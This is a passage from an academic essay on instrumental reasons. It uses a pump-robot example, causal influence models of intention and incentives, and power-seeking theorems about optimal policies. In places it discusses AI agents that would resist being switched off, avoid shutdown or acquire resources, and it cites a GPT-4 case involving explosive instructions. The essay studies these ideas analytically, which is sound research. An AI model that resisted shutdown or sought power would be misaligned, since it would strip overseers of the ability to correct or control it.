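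The facilitative principle derives reasons from the worth of an action, whether or not anyone has made it a goal. Raz's would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill someone, and a mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees that adopting an end does not by itself give you a reason to pursue it. If the pump were worthless, the principle would give none of the robots a reason to reset the switch. Bostrom's thesis covers all sorts of goals, including worthless ones, so an argument about reasons to pursue them needs a theory that ties reasons to what the agent wants. Sharadin's reconstruction relies on such a theory.

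Broome has attacked the principle on other grounds. If you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, you could eat the lunch in front of you or kill yourself, and he finds it obvious that you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Replying to critics in *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) is prepared to accept that you do have such a reason, though much stronger reasons ordinarily outweigh it. The dispute is about how many of the possible plans one has a reason to adopt, and it does not affect the claim that a reason can exist before anyone notices it.

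Bernard Williams reached a similar view of unknown reasons from a different starting point. In his *Internal and external reasons*, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he does. If the man does drink it, we can still explain this as something he did for a reason, and he acted rationally relative to his false belief. Similarly, the falsely certain robot has no reason to go straight to the start button, which will do nothing, but doing so makes sense given what it believes.

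Conversely, Williams says that someone has a reason without knowing it if he is ignorant of a fact that would dispose him to act if he knew it. Williams ties a person's reasons to what that person already cares about, whereas Raz ties them to what is worth doing, so they disagree about the would-be murderer. But they agree that someone can have a reason to use a means he does not know about.

Williams, unlike Raz, requires the unknown fact to bear on the person's actions in a "fairly close and immediate" way. Otherwise, we say only that the person *would* have a reason if he knew the fact. Williams does not work out where the line falls, but he thinks it must have to do with whether the ignorance helps explain what the person does. A switch in the next room seems close enough, since the robot's ignorance of it explains why the robot went straight to the button. If the pump instead depended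 on a permit from a distant office, under a regulation everyone had forgotten, it would be more natural to say that the robot would have a reason to apply if it knew of the regulation.

### Two standards for one action

The facilitative principle and the instrumental principle appear to conflict over the unaware robot, but they do so only if what the robot has reason to do is the same as what it would be rational for it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what an agent ought to do or has reason to do, which is what people ask about when they deliberate or give advice, from what would be rational, which is a matter of which actions and attitudes would cohere with the rest of the agent's attitudes. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way says that what you ought to do depends on the facts of your situation, some of which you may not know,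 whereas what rationality requires depends only on your attitudes towards your situation.

The unaware robot can then have a reason to reset the switch without being irrational for failing to do so. The robot that believes in the lever has no reason to pull it, but is incoherent if it keeps its goal and belief without intending to pull it. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, compares these two standards to two standards for belief. In one sense you ought to believe what is true, and in another what your evidence supports, even when the evidence is misleading. Raz complained that Sobel had mistaken the facilitative principle for something much more ambitious, but the comparison with belief does not depend on how Sobel read that principle.

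An agent can also do what it has reason to do by making a mistake. In Sobel's example, a woman wrongly believes that the valuable thing is at A and the worthless one is at B. She goes to B because she is not paying attention to her own beliefs. The valuable thing is there, but her thinking has still gone wrong. A falsely certain robot is lucky in the same way if it sets off for the start button, takes a wrong turn and bumps into the switch.

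Which standard matters depends on why one is asking. A colleague who knows about the switch and wants to advise the robot should tell it to reset the switch. Someone who wants to predict what the robot will do if left alone needs to know what it believes. Williams makes a related point about reasons that supposedly hold whatever a person's motives are. He says the truth of a claim about such a reason could never explain an action by itself. Some psychological link would also be needed, and he thinks it would have to be belief. Likewise, a reason the robot does not know about cannot explain why it would set off for the switch room.

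Speaking of an "ideally rational" agent can easily blur the two standards. Sobel notes that many philosophers who base reasons on an agent's own concerns ask what the agent would choose with vastly better information. Such an agent would take every necessary means that was worth taking, but only because we have assumed that it knows the relevant facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one of the positions between the two standards, that an agent's reasons depend on the evidence available to it, whatever it has made of that evidence. On this view, the man might have a reason to drink the petrol if somebody had poured it into a bottle labelled as gin. The unaware robot would have a reason to reset the switch if an open manual lay beside it, even if it never looked at the page, but not if nothing around it gave evidence of a switch. The robot with the unread manual could also be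 criticised for not looking at it.

### Having a goal but no means

People often settle on an end before they know how to achieve it. This is central to Michael Bratman's account of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which holds that plans are typically partial. For example, you might decide to visit a friend next week before deciding how to get there. The plan will fail unless you work out the means in time. On Bratman's account, rationality requires you to fill in the plan as far as you believe you now need to.

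An agent may not need to intend the means yet, because there may be plenty of time. Raz gives the example of deciding two weeks ahead to visit a friend in Covent Garden. Two hours before the visit, he has not chosen between the underground, a bus, a taxi and walking, and he does not need to yet, because no route takes more than an hour. He may also intend to buy a house in five years without having formed any intention about how. He thinks it can be rational not to intend a step until one has chosen a plan, even if every possible plan includes that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly counts an agent as incoherent only if it believes it must intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student who knows she will one day have to submit the final paperwork need not intend to do so today, because she may trust herself to intend it when the time comes.

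The robot with known unawareness has a torn manual and until evening to get the pump running. It is convinced that the missing words describe a step it needs, but there is no particular step it believes it must take, so it does not violate the instrumental principle by having no intention to reset the switch. But looking for the missing instruction is itself a means. Suppose the robot believes that it will get the pump running only if it finds out what the step is, and that it will find out only if it now intends to look. We can then substitute "look for the missing instruction" for M in Brunero's formula. If the robot keeps its goal and its beliefs but does not intend to look, it is incoherent in the ordinary way.

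This result does not require a separate duty to inquire. The robot can avoid irrationality in the usual three ways, by looking for the missing words, giving up on the pump, or finding grounds for thinking that the words do not matter. It can also wait if it believes that a colleague will bring a complete manual at noon, much as the traveller to Venice can rely on the donkey. If it decides to look, its plan is still partial, because it has to settle whether to search the desk or ask someone. It may search sensibly, find nothing and fail without ever having been irrational.

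The strength of the requirement to look depends on how sure the agent is that it needs to. The robot at the safe may believe only that it will very probably fail unless it finds the code. The words missing from the manual might be a minor instruction such as "wipe the casing". An agent with such doubts has to weigh the downsides of looking against the value of the information it might gain, and the instrumental principle does not provide that comparison.

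The robot that has never conceived of the switch also has a plan, which is to go to the start button and press it. This plan is missing the same step as the plan of the robot with the torn manual. But it contains everything the unaware robot believes it needs, so it already satisfies Bratman's requirement, as does the falsely certain robot's plan. Neither robot's intentions put it under pressure to look for further steps.

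### When ignorance is itself a rational failing

Rationality involves more than coherence at a given moment. In a passage Raz quotes with approval, Bratman says that when we judge whether an agent is rational, we look at the processes that led to its intentions and the habits of thinking behind them. Raz's own standards for deliberation include the ability to re-examine one's conclusions when appropriate, and he calls failures of this kind dogmatism and pig-headedness. He reserves "instrumental irrationality" for failures to react properly to reasons the agent *perceives*. An ignorant agent may therefore be free of instrumental irrationality but still open to criticism for how it became or stayed ignorant.

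The clearest case is a robot that could work out the link from what it already believes. Suppose it believes that the pump is a 2019 model, and that if the pump is a 2019 model, it will not start until someone resets the switch. The robot has never put these beliefs together, so it goes straight to the button. Brunero discusses a requirement of rationality called Closure: if you believe P and believe that if P then Q, you must believe Q. The robot violates Closure, although its intentions fit its beliefs, since it does not believe that the switch must be reset. Taken literally, Closure is too demanding, since nobody draws every conclusion that follows from what they believe. But the robot had every reason to draw this one, because it is trying to start the pump.

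A robot can also neglect its evidence. If it has pressed the button on ten evenings, got nothing each time and is still certain that the button works by itself, Raz's charge of dogmatism fits it well. The charge also fits a robot that ignores a notice on the pump telling users to read the manual first. Raz accepts, in a related discussion of when it is too early to choose a means, that it can be irrational for a person not to know something. These robots are in a position to know that their plan is doubtful.

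Sometimes the failing is an earlier decision. Suppose a robot skipped the morning briefing because it suspected that it would hear about a tedious trip. By evening it does not know that the switch exists, and its attitudes are as coherent as those of any unaware robot. If anything deserves criticism, it is the robot's decision to stay away, made while it still suspected that there was something to learn. Assessing only its evening attitudes would miss that decision, but Bratman can take it into account because he considers the process that produced those attitudes.

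The original unaware robot has done none of these things. It has only one attempt, so it has not seen the button fail. If it also had no manual, notice or briefing, nothing it believed or observed gave it grounds to suspect that its plan was incomplete. It had a reason to reset the switch, at least on the views of Raz and Williams, and it will not get the pump running. But we have no grounds to call it irrational under either the instrumental principle or the standards for good deliberation.

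## How causal models represent an agent that misses the link

Computer scientists can write an agent's model and its environment in the same notation, the *structural causal influence model* (SCIM). A SCIM is a diagram of causes and effects, with a formula for each effect and a gap where the agent's decision goes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses SCIMs to work out which parts of its environment an agent would gain by controlling. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses them to define what an agent intends.

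### The parts of the model

A SCIM has three kinds of variables. *Chance variables* describe how the world turns out, *decision variables* describe what the agent chooses, and *utility variables* describe what it gains or loses. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

In the pump problem, the decision D has three possible values: reset the switch and then press start, press start straight away, or do nothing. S, B and P are chance variables that equal either 1 or 0. S is 1 if the switch ends up in its reset position, B is 1 if the robot presses the button, and P is 1 if the pump is running by evening. The utility variable U is the number of points the robot gets.

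Every variable except the decision has a *structural function*, which computes its value from its direct causes. S is 1 if the robot chose to reset the switch, and B is 1 unless it chose to do nothing. The pump's function is

$$P = B \times S,$$

so the pump runs only if the robot has pressed the button and the switch is in position. U is 10P, minus 3 if the robot makes the trip. Randomness comes from *exogenous variables*, which are outside factors that have probabilities but no causes within the model. The original pump needs none, but the worn pump that starts 6 times in 10 would need one.

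The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, which is called its policy. An arrow into the decision, called an *information link*, marks something the agent observes before it chooses. If a lamp showed the robot whether someone had already reset the switch, a link would run from the lamp to D, and the policy could be "make the trip only if the lamp is red". Our robot has no lamp, so its policy is just one of the three options.

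Once the policy is in place, one can calculate every other variable and the effect of an *intervention*, which replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. For example, if the robot goes straight to the button but an intervention sets S to 1, the pump runs and the robot gets 10. Everitt et al. and Ward et al. use only models with one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process.

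### The same pump in two graphs

A SCIM can represent the world as the agent believes it to be (the subjective reading) or as it is (the objective reading). Ward and colleagues use the subjective reading to define intention, since what an agent intends depends on its beliefs, and the objective reading to infer intentions from behaviour.

The falsely certain robot's model has the same variables as the environment and nearly the same functions. The only difference is that its function for the pump is P = B, so the arrow from S to P is missing:

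$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Environment:} &\quad D \to B \to P \to U, \quad D \to S \to P, \quad D \to U \\
\text{Robot's model:} &\quad D \to B \to P \to U, \quad D \to S, \quad D \to U
\end{aligned}$$

The robot knows that it can move the switch, but in its graph the only effect of doing so is the loss of 3 points for the trip, shown by the arrow directly from D to U. The missing arrow changes the value of only one option.

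| The robot's choice | Points in the environment | Points according to the falsely certain robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the switch, then press start | 7 | 7 |
| Press start straight away | 0 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, build this split between model and environment into their framework. Their agent chooses the policy that maximises expected utility in its own model, then acts in a world described by a separate, true model. They see no reason in principle to expect the two models to match. They call an agent *grounded* if its model gives the right probabilities for what would follow from each of its possible decisions. The falsely certain robot is not grounded, because it is wrong about one of its three options. In the pump example, grounding supplies premise 3, that the agent believes in the link.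 Bellot and colleagues assume grounding, and think the assumption might be reasonable for a system that learned by reinforcement in the same environment.

The unaware robot's graph is smaller still, with no S and only two values for its decision, pressing start and doing nothing. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø suggest in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) that we can interpret an agent that always neglects a variable's influence as unaware of the variable, "or at least unaware of its relevance". This groups the unaware robot with the falsely certain one. The grouping doesn't change the prediction for a single unprompted choice, since both robots go straight to the button.

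Separate graphs matter even more when agents have to predict each other. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) points out that multi-agent influence diagrams, the usual extension of these models to games, assume that all players share correct beliefs about the world and one another. It instead gives each agent its own model, which includes a model of what the other agents believe. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) had already represented agents with conflicting mental models, and in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) the players have private probabilities for which causal graph is true. A guard who wants the pump to stay off will lock the switch room if she considers only the environment's graph, but she doesn't need to if she knows that the robot's own graph lacks the arrow.

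### When an agent intends an outcome

Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the same outcome were guaranteed under that action. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to be wrecked anyway.

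Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and Y the variable whose outcome is in question. Leaving aside a refinement for chance, the test is whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y = Y_{\pi}}\big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its policy π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if Y still took the value it has under π. Both expectations come from the agent's own model. Y can also be a set of variables, because agents sometimes act for several reasons at once. A set does not qualify if the inequality still holds after we drop a variable from it, which keeps side effects out.

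The informed robot expects 7 from resetting the switch first. Going straight to the button would normally yield 0, but would yield 10 if the switch were sure to be in its reset position. Since 10 is at least 7, the robot intends the switch to be in that position. It also intends the pump to run, because doing nothing would yield 10 if the pump were sure to run. It does not intend the tyre marks it leaves in the corridor, since guaranteeing them would not improve either alternative.

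Ward and colleagues apply their test to a coffee-fetching robot that has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. If any of these steps were sure to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan, so it intends each of them. They conclude that a robot that achieves its goal intentionally causes all the necessary steps in the plan. This is correct if the causal graph is the robot's own model, but it can be false if the graph describes the environment. Suppose someone tries to cut the power but can't reach the mains switch because the robot has parked in front of it. If the robot doesn't know the switch is there, it did not intend to block it, even though it could not have made the coffee otherwise.

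Their example of a man called Louis, taken from the philosophical literature, shows the dependence on belief. Louis wants to kill his uncle. Driving to his uncle's house, he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are the same person in the objective model, but in Louis's model they are two people, and killing one has no effect on the other. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

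Louis also lost control of the car, but his ignorance is enough to explain why he lacked the intention. Suppose he had deliberately swerved to avoid a lorry, knowing that he would hit the pedestrian. As far as he knew, the pedestrian's death would still have been a side effect, and he would have been no more willing to hit the lorry if the death had been guaranteed either way.

The test also handles habits correctly. A falsely certain robot might reset the switch every evening out of habit. In its model, going straight to the button yields 10 and doing nothing yields 0, whether or not the switch is in position. Guaranteeing that the switch is in position would improve neither option, so by this test the robot does not intend that position. The robot takes the necessary step and gets its pump running, but it does not pursue that step as a means.

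### From decision to outcome to utility

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened in the model without the decision. So an agent does not intend an outcome that it believes will be the same whatever it does. In their example, a recommendation system tries to maximise viewing time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app still running, which gives the system an excellent score. If nothing the system recommends affects whether users fall asleep, it does not intend to keep a sleeping user "watching". An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite result, because it counts the best outcome that might occur as intended even if the agent can't influence it.

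A robot can therefore know that the pump depends on the switch and still not intend to reset the switch. Suppose it wrongly believes that the door to the switch room is locked. Its graph contains the arrow from S to P, but not the one from D to S. It would like the switch to be in position but believes it cannot reset it. The robot that counts on its colleague to reset the switch every evening also lacks the arrow from D to S, because it believes that S will be 1 whatever it does.

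Ward and colleagues turn this into a test on the graph. An agent can intend an outcome only if its graph has a path of arrows from the decision to the outcome and from there to utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to utility, guaranteeing it does not affect the agent's utility. In both cases, the definition excludes the outcome as superfluous. They also prove a converse, that for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some structural functions, though not necessarily all.

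The same criterion applies to what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe this as an incentive to control something that the agent is both able and willing to control. They explain it by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy influences the world only through the variable X, and the other influences it in every other way. There is an incentive to control X if the copy that acts through X makes a difference to utility. In symbols, and leaving out what the agent observes, the condition is that for every optimal policy π\* there is a decision d such that

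$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[U_{X_d}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[U],$$

where $X_d$ is the value X would have if the agent had chosen d.

In the environment's graph, the optimal policy for the pump is to reset the switch and press start, which earns 7. If the copy that controls the switch is instead set to "press start straight away", the switch stays as it was. The other copy still makes the trip and presses the button, but the pump does not run and the robot ends up with −3. Since −3 differs from 7, there is an incentive to control the switch. In the falsely certain robot's graph, the optimal policy is to go straight to the button, which earns 10 whatever the switch's position, so that graph contains no incentive to control the switch.

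An incentive in the environment's graph therefore does not predict whether an agent whose own graph lacks the arrow will pursue the step as a means. All five robots face the same environment, so they all have the same incentive in this objective sense. Everitt and colleagues want to predict what systems will do when trained to optimise an objective in a given environment, and their definition covers only optimal policies. The falsely certain robot's policy is optimal only in its own model, so the definition does not apply to what it does.

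The difference matters in one of their own examples, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its posts change users' opinions, and users with different opinions click on different things, so there is an incentive to influence opinions. They suggest removing this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. But a system that did not represent the effect of posts on opinions would not try to change opinions to get clicks, even under the original reward. Its designers could still find the incentive in the objective graph.

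Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, and add that these relationships often follow directly from how designers set up the agent and its objective. The knowledge required is the analyst's, and an analyst can have the right causal graph even when the agent's own is wrong.

The graph also leaves out quantities. If the robot lost 11 points for the trip instead of 3, the arrows would stay the same, but even an informed robot would do better to stay at home. The switch's position would then not affect its points, so the incentive would disappear although the path remained.

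### How sure the robot has to be

The uncertain robot does not know which of the two graphs is right. Halpern and colleagues assign such an agent a probability for each causal model it considers possible. For a single choice, the value of an action is its average utility across those models, weighted by their probabilities. The robot gives probability p to the model with the link and 1 − p to the model without it. If we average the two columns of points in the table with these weights, the robot makes the trip when 10p exceeds 3, which is the familiar threshold of p > 0.3.

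This threshold applies only because the robot must choose before it has tried the pump. If it could press the button and still have time for the trip, it would press first and go to the switch only if nothing happened. That plan is worth 10(1 − p) + 7p, or 10 − 3p, which is more than 7 for any p below 1. Even a robot with p at 0.01 would then go to the switch if the link was real. A SCIM would represent this plan with an information link from the result of the first press to a second decision.

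It is less clear whether the uncertain robot *intends* the switch to be in position. We can model both possibilities together by adding an exogenous variable that is 1 with probability p and determines whether the link exists. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend an outcome in some settings of the exogenous variables and not in others. With p at 0.5, going straight to the button has an expected value of 5. Guaranteeing the switch's position in the setting where the link exists raises this to 10, which is more than the 7 the robot expects from its own policy. Guaranteeing it where there is no link adds nothing. The robot therefore intends the switch's position only if the link exists. This is a little odd, because the robot went to the switch for the same reason in both cases. It seems better to say that it pursued the reset as a means whenever it went to the switch to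 guard against the link.

A falsely certain robot might get another chance the following evening. Halpern and colleagues contrast two agents in this position. A colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, not realising that people will breed cobras to collect it. The number of snakes rises, which is impossible according to his model, so he has to revise it. An imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never find out that it would. The falsely certain robot is like the governor, because its pump doesn't start, which contradicts its model. The robot that pulls a disconnected lever before starting its pump is like the tribe, because the pump keeps starting. When a step is strictly necessary, an agent that tries to skip it gets evidence that something is wrong.

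Evidence that an agent's model is wrong may not show what is wrong with it. In the governor example, Halpern and colleagues stipulate that he adopts the true model once his own has failed. A robot whose pump stays silent might instead conclude that the button is broken.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

Engineers can seldom inspect an AI system's causal model directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. An observer watches the agent's policy in the actual environment, then fixes one of the outcomes that the policy brings about. If the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome (again with a condition that excludes anything superfluous). For example, if someone resets the switch for the informed robot and tells it, the robot goes straight to the button, so it intended the switch to be in position.

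They try the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instruct it to get a user to say "banana" and tell it that the user will do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steers the user towards "monkey" and moves on to "banana" once the user has said it. It intended the intermediate step, according to the behavioural test. But the instructions stated the link, so GPT-4 was in the same position as the informed robot, and the result does not show whether it would have found the link unaided.

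Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it follows a best policy in the environment under every possible intervention, and it must switch policies only when doing so makes it strictly better off. An agent that misses the link fails the first condition even without an intervention. The best policy for the pump includes the reset, and the falsely certain robot does not follow that policy. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that such an agent's behaviour reveals its intentions.

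The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose that pressing the button lowers the robot's score by a tenth of a point. The falsely certain robot presses it anyway, and the pump stays silent. To apply the behavioural test, we fix the outcome its policy actually produced, a silent pump, and tell the robot. It now has no reason to press the button, so it stays where it is. Because its behaviour has changed, the robot intended the pump to stay silent by the behavioural definition, even though in its own model it intended the pump to run.

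Ward and colleagues discuss a real case in which a missing belief might make the test give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 at a user's request, but refused when the prompt also said that the user already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, like Louis, may not have made the connection until the added sentence named the explosive. In that case, the sentence not only fixed the outcome but also changed GPT-4's causal model. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, but the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They leave both explanations open, and note that the test requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's.

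Even a grounded agent's behaviour may not reveal its model. Bellot and colleagues construct two models for a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Both models give the same probability for everything an observer could record. But if a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the treatments' success rates are 80% and 20% in one model and 40% and 80% in the other. An observer who has seen only the original patients can't tell which treatment the AI would then choose.

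Observers of the pump similarly cannot tell whether a robot that goes straight to the button gives the link a probability of 0.2, is certain that there is no link, or has never thought of the switch. Making a running pump worth more would help to distinguish these cases. If it were worth 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the robot with p at 0.2 would go to the switch. A robot with p at 0.01 would go only if a running pump were worth more than 300 points. A robot that is certain there is no link, or that has never thought of the switch, would not go at any value.

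## What the power-seeking theorems assume the agent knows

Several mathematical results, called *power-seeking theorems*, start from a description of an environment and conclude that agents with most goals would take whatever step gives them more resources or options. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines what these results imply about existential risk from AI. According to Tarsney, Thorstad argues that they do not show what they purport to. The theorems also bear on premise 3, that the agent believes in the link. They seem to rule out a robot that has never thought of the switch, but each of them relies on what the agent knows or believes about its actions.

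### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe that consists of separate regions. Each region has a state. One rule gives the region's next state after the agent acts there, and another gives the resources that the action uses up or produces. Resources determine which actions are available, so an agent might need fuel before it can do anything in a distant region. A strategy is a sequence of actions together with an allocation of resources to regions. It is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action when the time comes. The agent's utility U is the sum of the utilities it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks the best feasible strategy:

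$$a^{*} = \underset{a \,\in\, \text{Feasible}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ U(a).$$

Suppose the agent does not care what happens in region i and can collect resources there at no lasting cost. Let u be the most it can achieve in the other regions without any resources from i. The main theorem is that if those resources would let the agent achieve more than u in the other regions, then every optimal strategy collects resources from i. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from i achieves at most u, and some feasible strategy achieves more. A further theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about region i, as long as the gain in the other regions exceeds the most it could lose in region i.

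They illustrate the theorem with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are two regions of three bits each, all 0, and the agent cares only about the first, it burns all three bits in the second and uses the energy to set all three bits in the first to 1, for a score of 3.

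Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that the bits in the second region yield no energy. It then thinks the best it can do is burn one bit in the first region and use the energy to change another, for a score of 1. It has no reason to touch the second region, although every optimal strategy uses up all the bits there. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this agent, because the agent does not choose by the formula above. The formula ranks all feasible strategies by what they would really achieve, so the proof assumes that the agent knows its environment.

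Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that assuming an agent can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming it is "more or less omniscient". They think their results indicate what an approximate maximiser would do if it could figure out how, but not when a limited agent would start doing it. They also suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring information about logical truths that are hard to compute. Their model cannot produce that goal because it assumes the agent already knows those truths.

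### Most rewards in a fixed environment

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes with fixed states, actions and transition probabilities, and vary the rewards. To say what "most" reward functions favour, they take a reward function R and swap its rewards between states in every possible way. The resulting functions form the *orbit* of R.

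Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run endings that the agent can bring about, such as staying in a particular state for ever. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, which means that swapping certain states turns each ending in D′ into a different one in D. Leaving aside a condition about overlaps, they prove that for an agent that maximises its average reward over time,

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : R' \text{ favours } D\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : R' \text{ favours } D'\}.$$

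Here a reward function favours D over D′ if some ending in D is optimal and none in D′ is. The proof pairs each function that favours D′ with one that favours D by swapping the rewards of the matched states. No two functions get the same partner, so those that favour D′ cannot outnumber those that favour D. Shutdown is usually a single ending from which the agent can reach no others, so optimal policies avoid it for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost gets one ending, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands.

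They also define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal policy does from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

V\* is the value of an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

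Neither the theorem nor the definition refers to beliefs. The theorem is about policies, and it applies to agents only when Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents. An agent that would follow an optimal policy whatever its reward function behaves as if it knew what all its actions do. The pairing argument also relies on this, because moving a high reward to another state changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent can find its way to that state.

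They warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, and in an appendix they consider an agent that has not learned its whole environment. They point out that some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Likewise, the robot at the safe could dial 471 but does not know that it should. In their example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two endings, or right, where there are three. But the right side offers an astronomical number of actions, and two of its endings each require one particular action. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find only the third.

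With independent random rewards, the best of the five endings is on the right 3/5 of the time, so an optimal agent usually goes right. The agent that knows of only three endings goes right 1/3 of the time. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second kind of power, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. Going right gives the agent more power than going left by the original measure, but less by the second.

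### A switch that opens three outcomes

The same thing can happen with the switch. Suppose the pump has a panel of four buttons, and each sends the water to a different tank. Button A always works, while B, C and D do nothing until someone resets the switch. The robot has time to press one button, and for now the trip to the switch loses it no points. The tanks are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the robot, in one of 24 possible orders.

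If the robot's model is true, it has a reason to reset the switch whenever B, C or D is worth the most, which happens in 18 of the 24 orders. In the other 6, tank A is worth the most and the reset makes no difference. The proportion is also 3/4 if we draw the four rewards independently from any single continuous distribution, because each tank is equally likely to have the highest reward.

Suppose the switch does nothing in the robot's model. The robot might believe that B, C and D never work, and so press A whatever the tanks are worth. Or it might believe that they already work, like the falsely certain robot with the original pump. It then goes straight to the button for the tank it wants most, which is dead in 18 of the 24 orders. The last column of the table gives each robot's average reward if the tanks are worth random amounts between 0 and 1 and a dead button earns nothing.

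| What the robot believes | Orders that give it a reason to reset | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The switch turns on B, C and D (true) | 18 of 24 | 0.8 |
| The switch does nothing, and B, C and D never work | 0 of 24 | 0.5 |
| The switch does nothing, and B, C and D already work | 0 of 24 | 0.2 |

A robot that sees no difference between going to the switch and staying put might still go and reset it, since the trip carries no penalty. But it would not be resetting the switch as a means to its goal.

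The theorem is about optimal policies in whatever MDP one chooses, so these robots are not counterexamples to it. One can also apply it to the MDP in the robot's model. If only button A works in that model, there is only one ending and so no tendency towards the switch. If the robot wrongly believes that a disconnected lever turns on B, C and D, then pulling the lever is optimal in its model for most rewards. To predict what an agent will do, one needs to know the options in its model, which can be fewer or more than its real options. A robot that has learned only that the switch turns on B has a reason to reset it in 12 of the 24 orders. If it knows about both B and C, it has a reason to do so in 16.

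Doubt has a more gradual effect. Suppose the trip loses the robot 0.1 points, and the robot gives probability p to the switch turning on B, C and D, and otherwise expects them to stay dead. It would see at the switch whether the reset had worked, and it could still press A if not. Let M be the highest of the three rewards behind the switch and a the reward for tank A. The trip is worthwhile if p(M − a) exceeds 0.1. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

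$$\frac{3}{4} - d + \frac{d^{4}}{4}, \qquad \text{where } d = \frac{0.1}{p} \le 1.$$

In this environment, about 65% of rewards favour the trip if the robot is certain of the link, 55% at p = 0.5, 27% at p = 0.2, and zero at p = 0.1 or below. Most rewards favour the trip only if p is above about 0.4.

### Random desires and random utilities

Gallow makes the agent's beliefs part of the setup. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents those desires with a function that scores each way the world could be by how well it satisfies them, and he picks this function at random. He then specifies a decision with n options and asks whether Sia, if she is ideally rational, is more likely than 1 in n to choose a particular one. This is a weak standard, since with five options, a 25% chance of choosing that one would meet it.

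Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" finds that Sia, a hypothetical agent with randomly selected desires, tends towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. It does not find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

Specifying the decision also requires stating how likely *Sia thinks* she is to be in each possible world. The results hold even if her beliefs are false, but the bias they predict is towards what she believes will leave less to chance or give her more choices. The robot that thinks buttons B, C and D never work believes the reset offers no further choices, so it does not have the third bias towards the switch.

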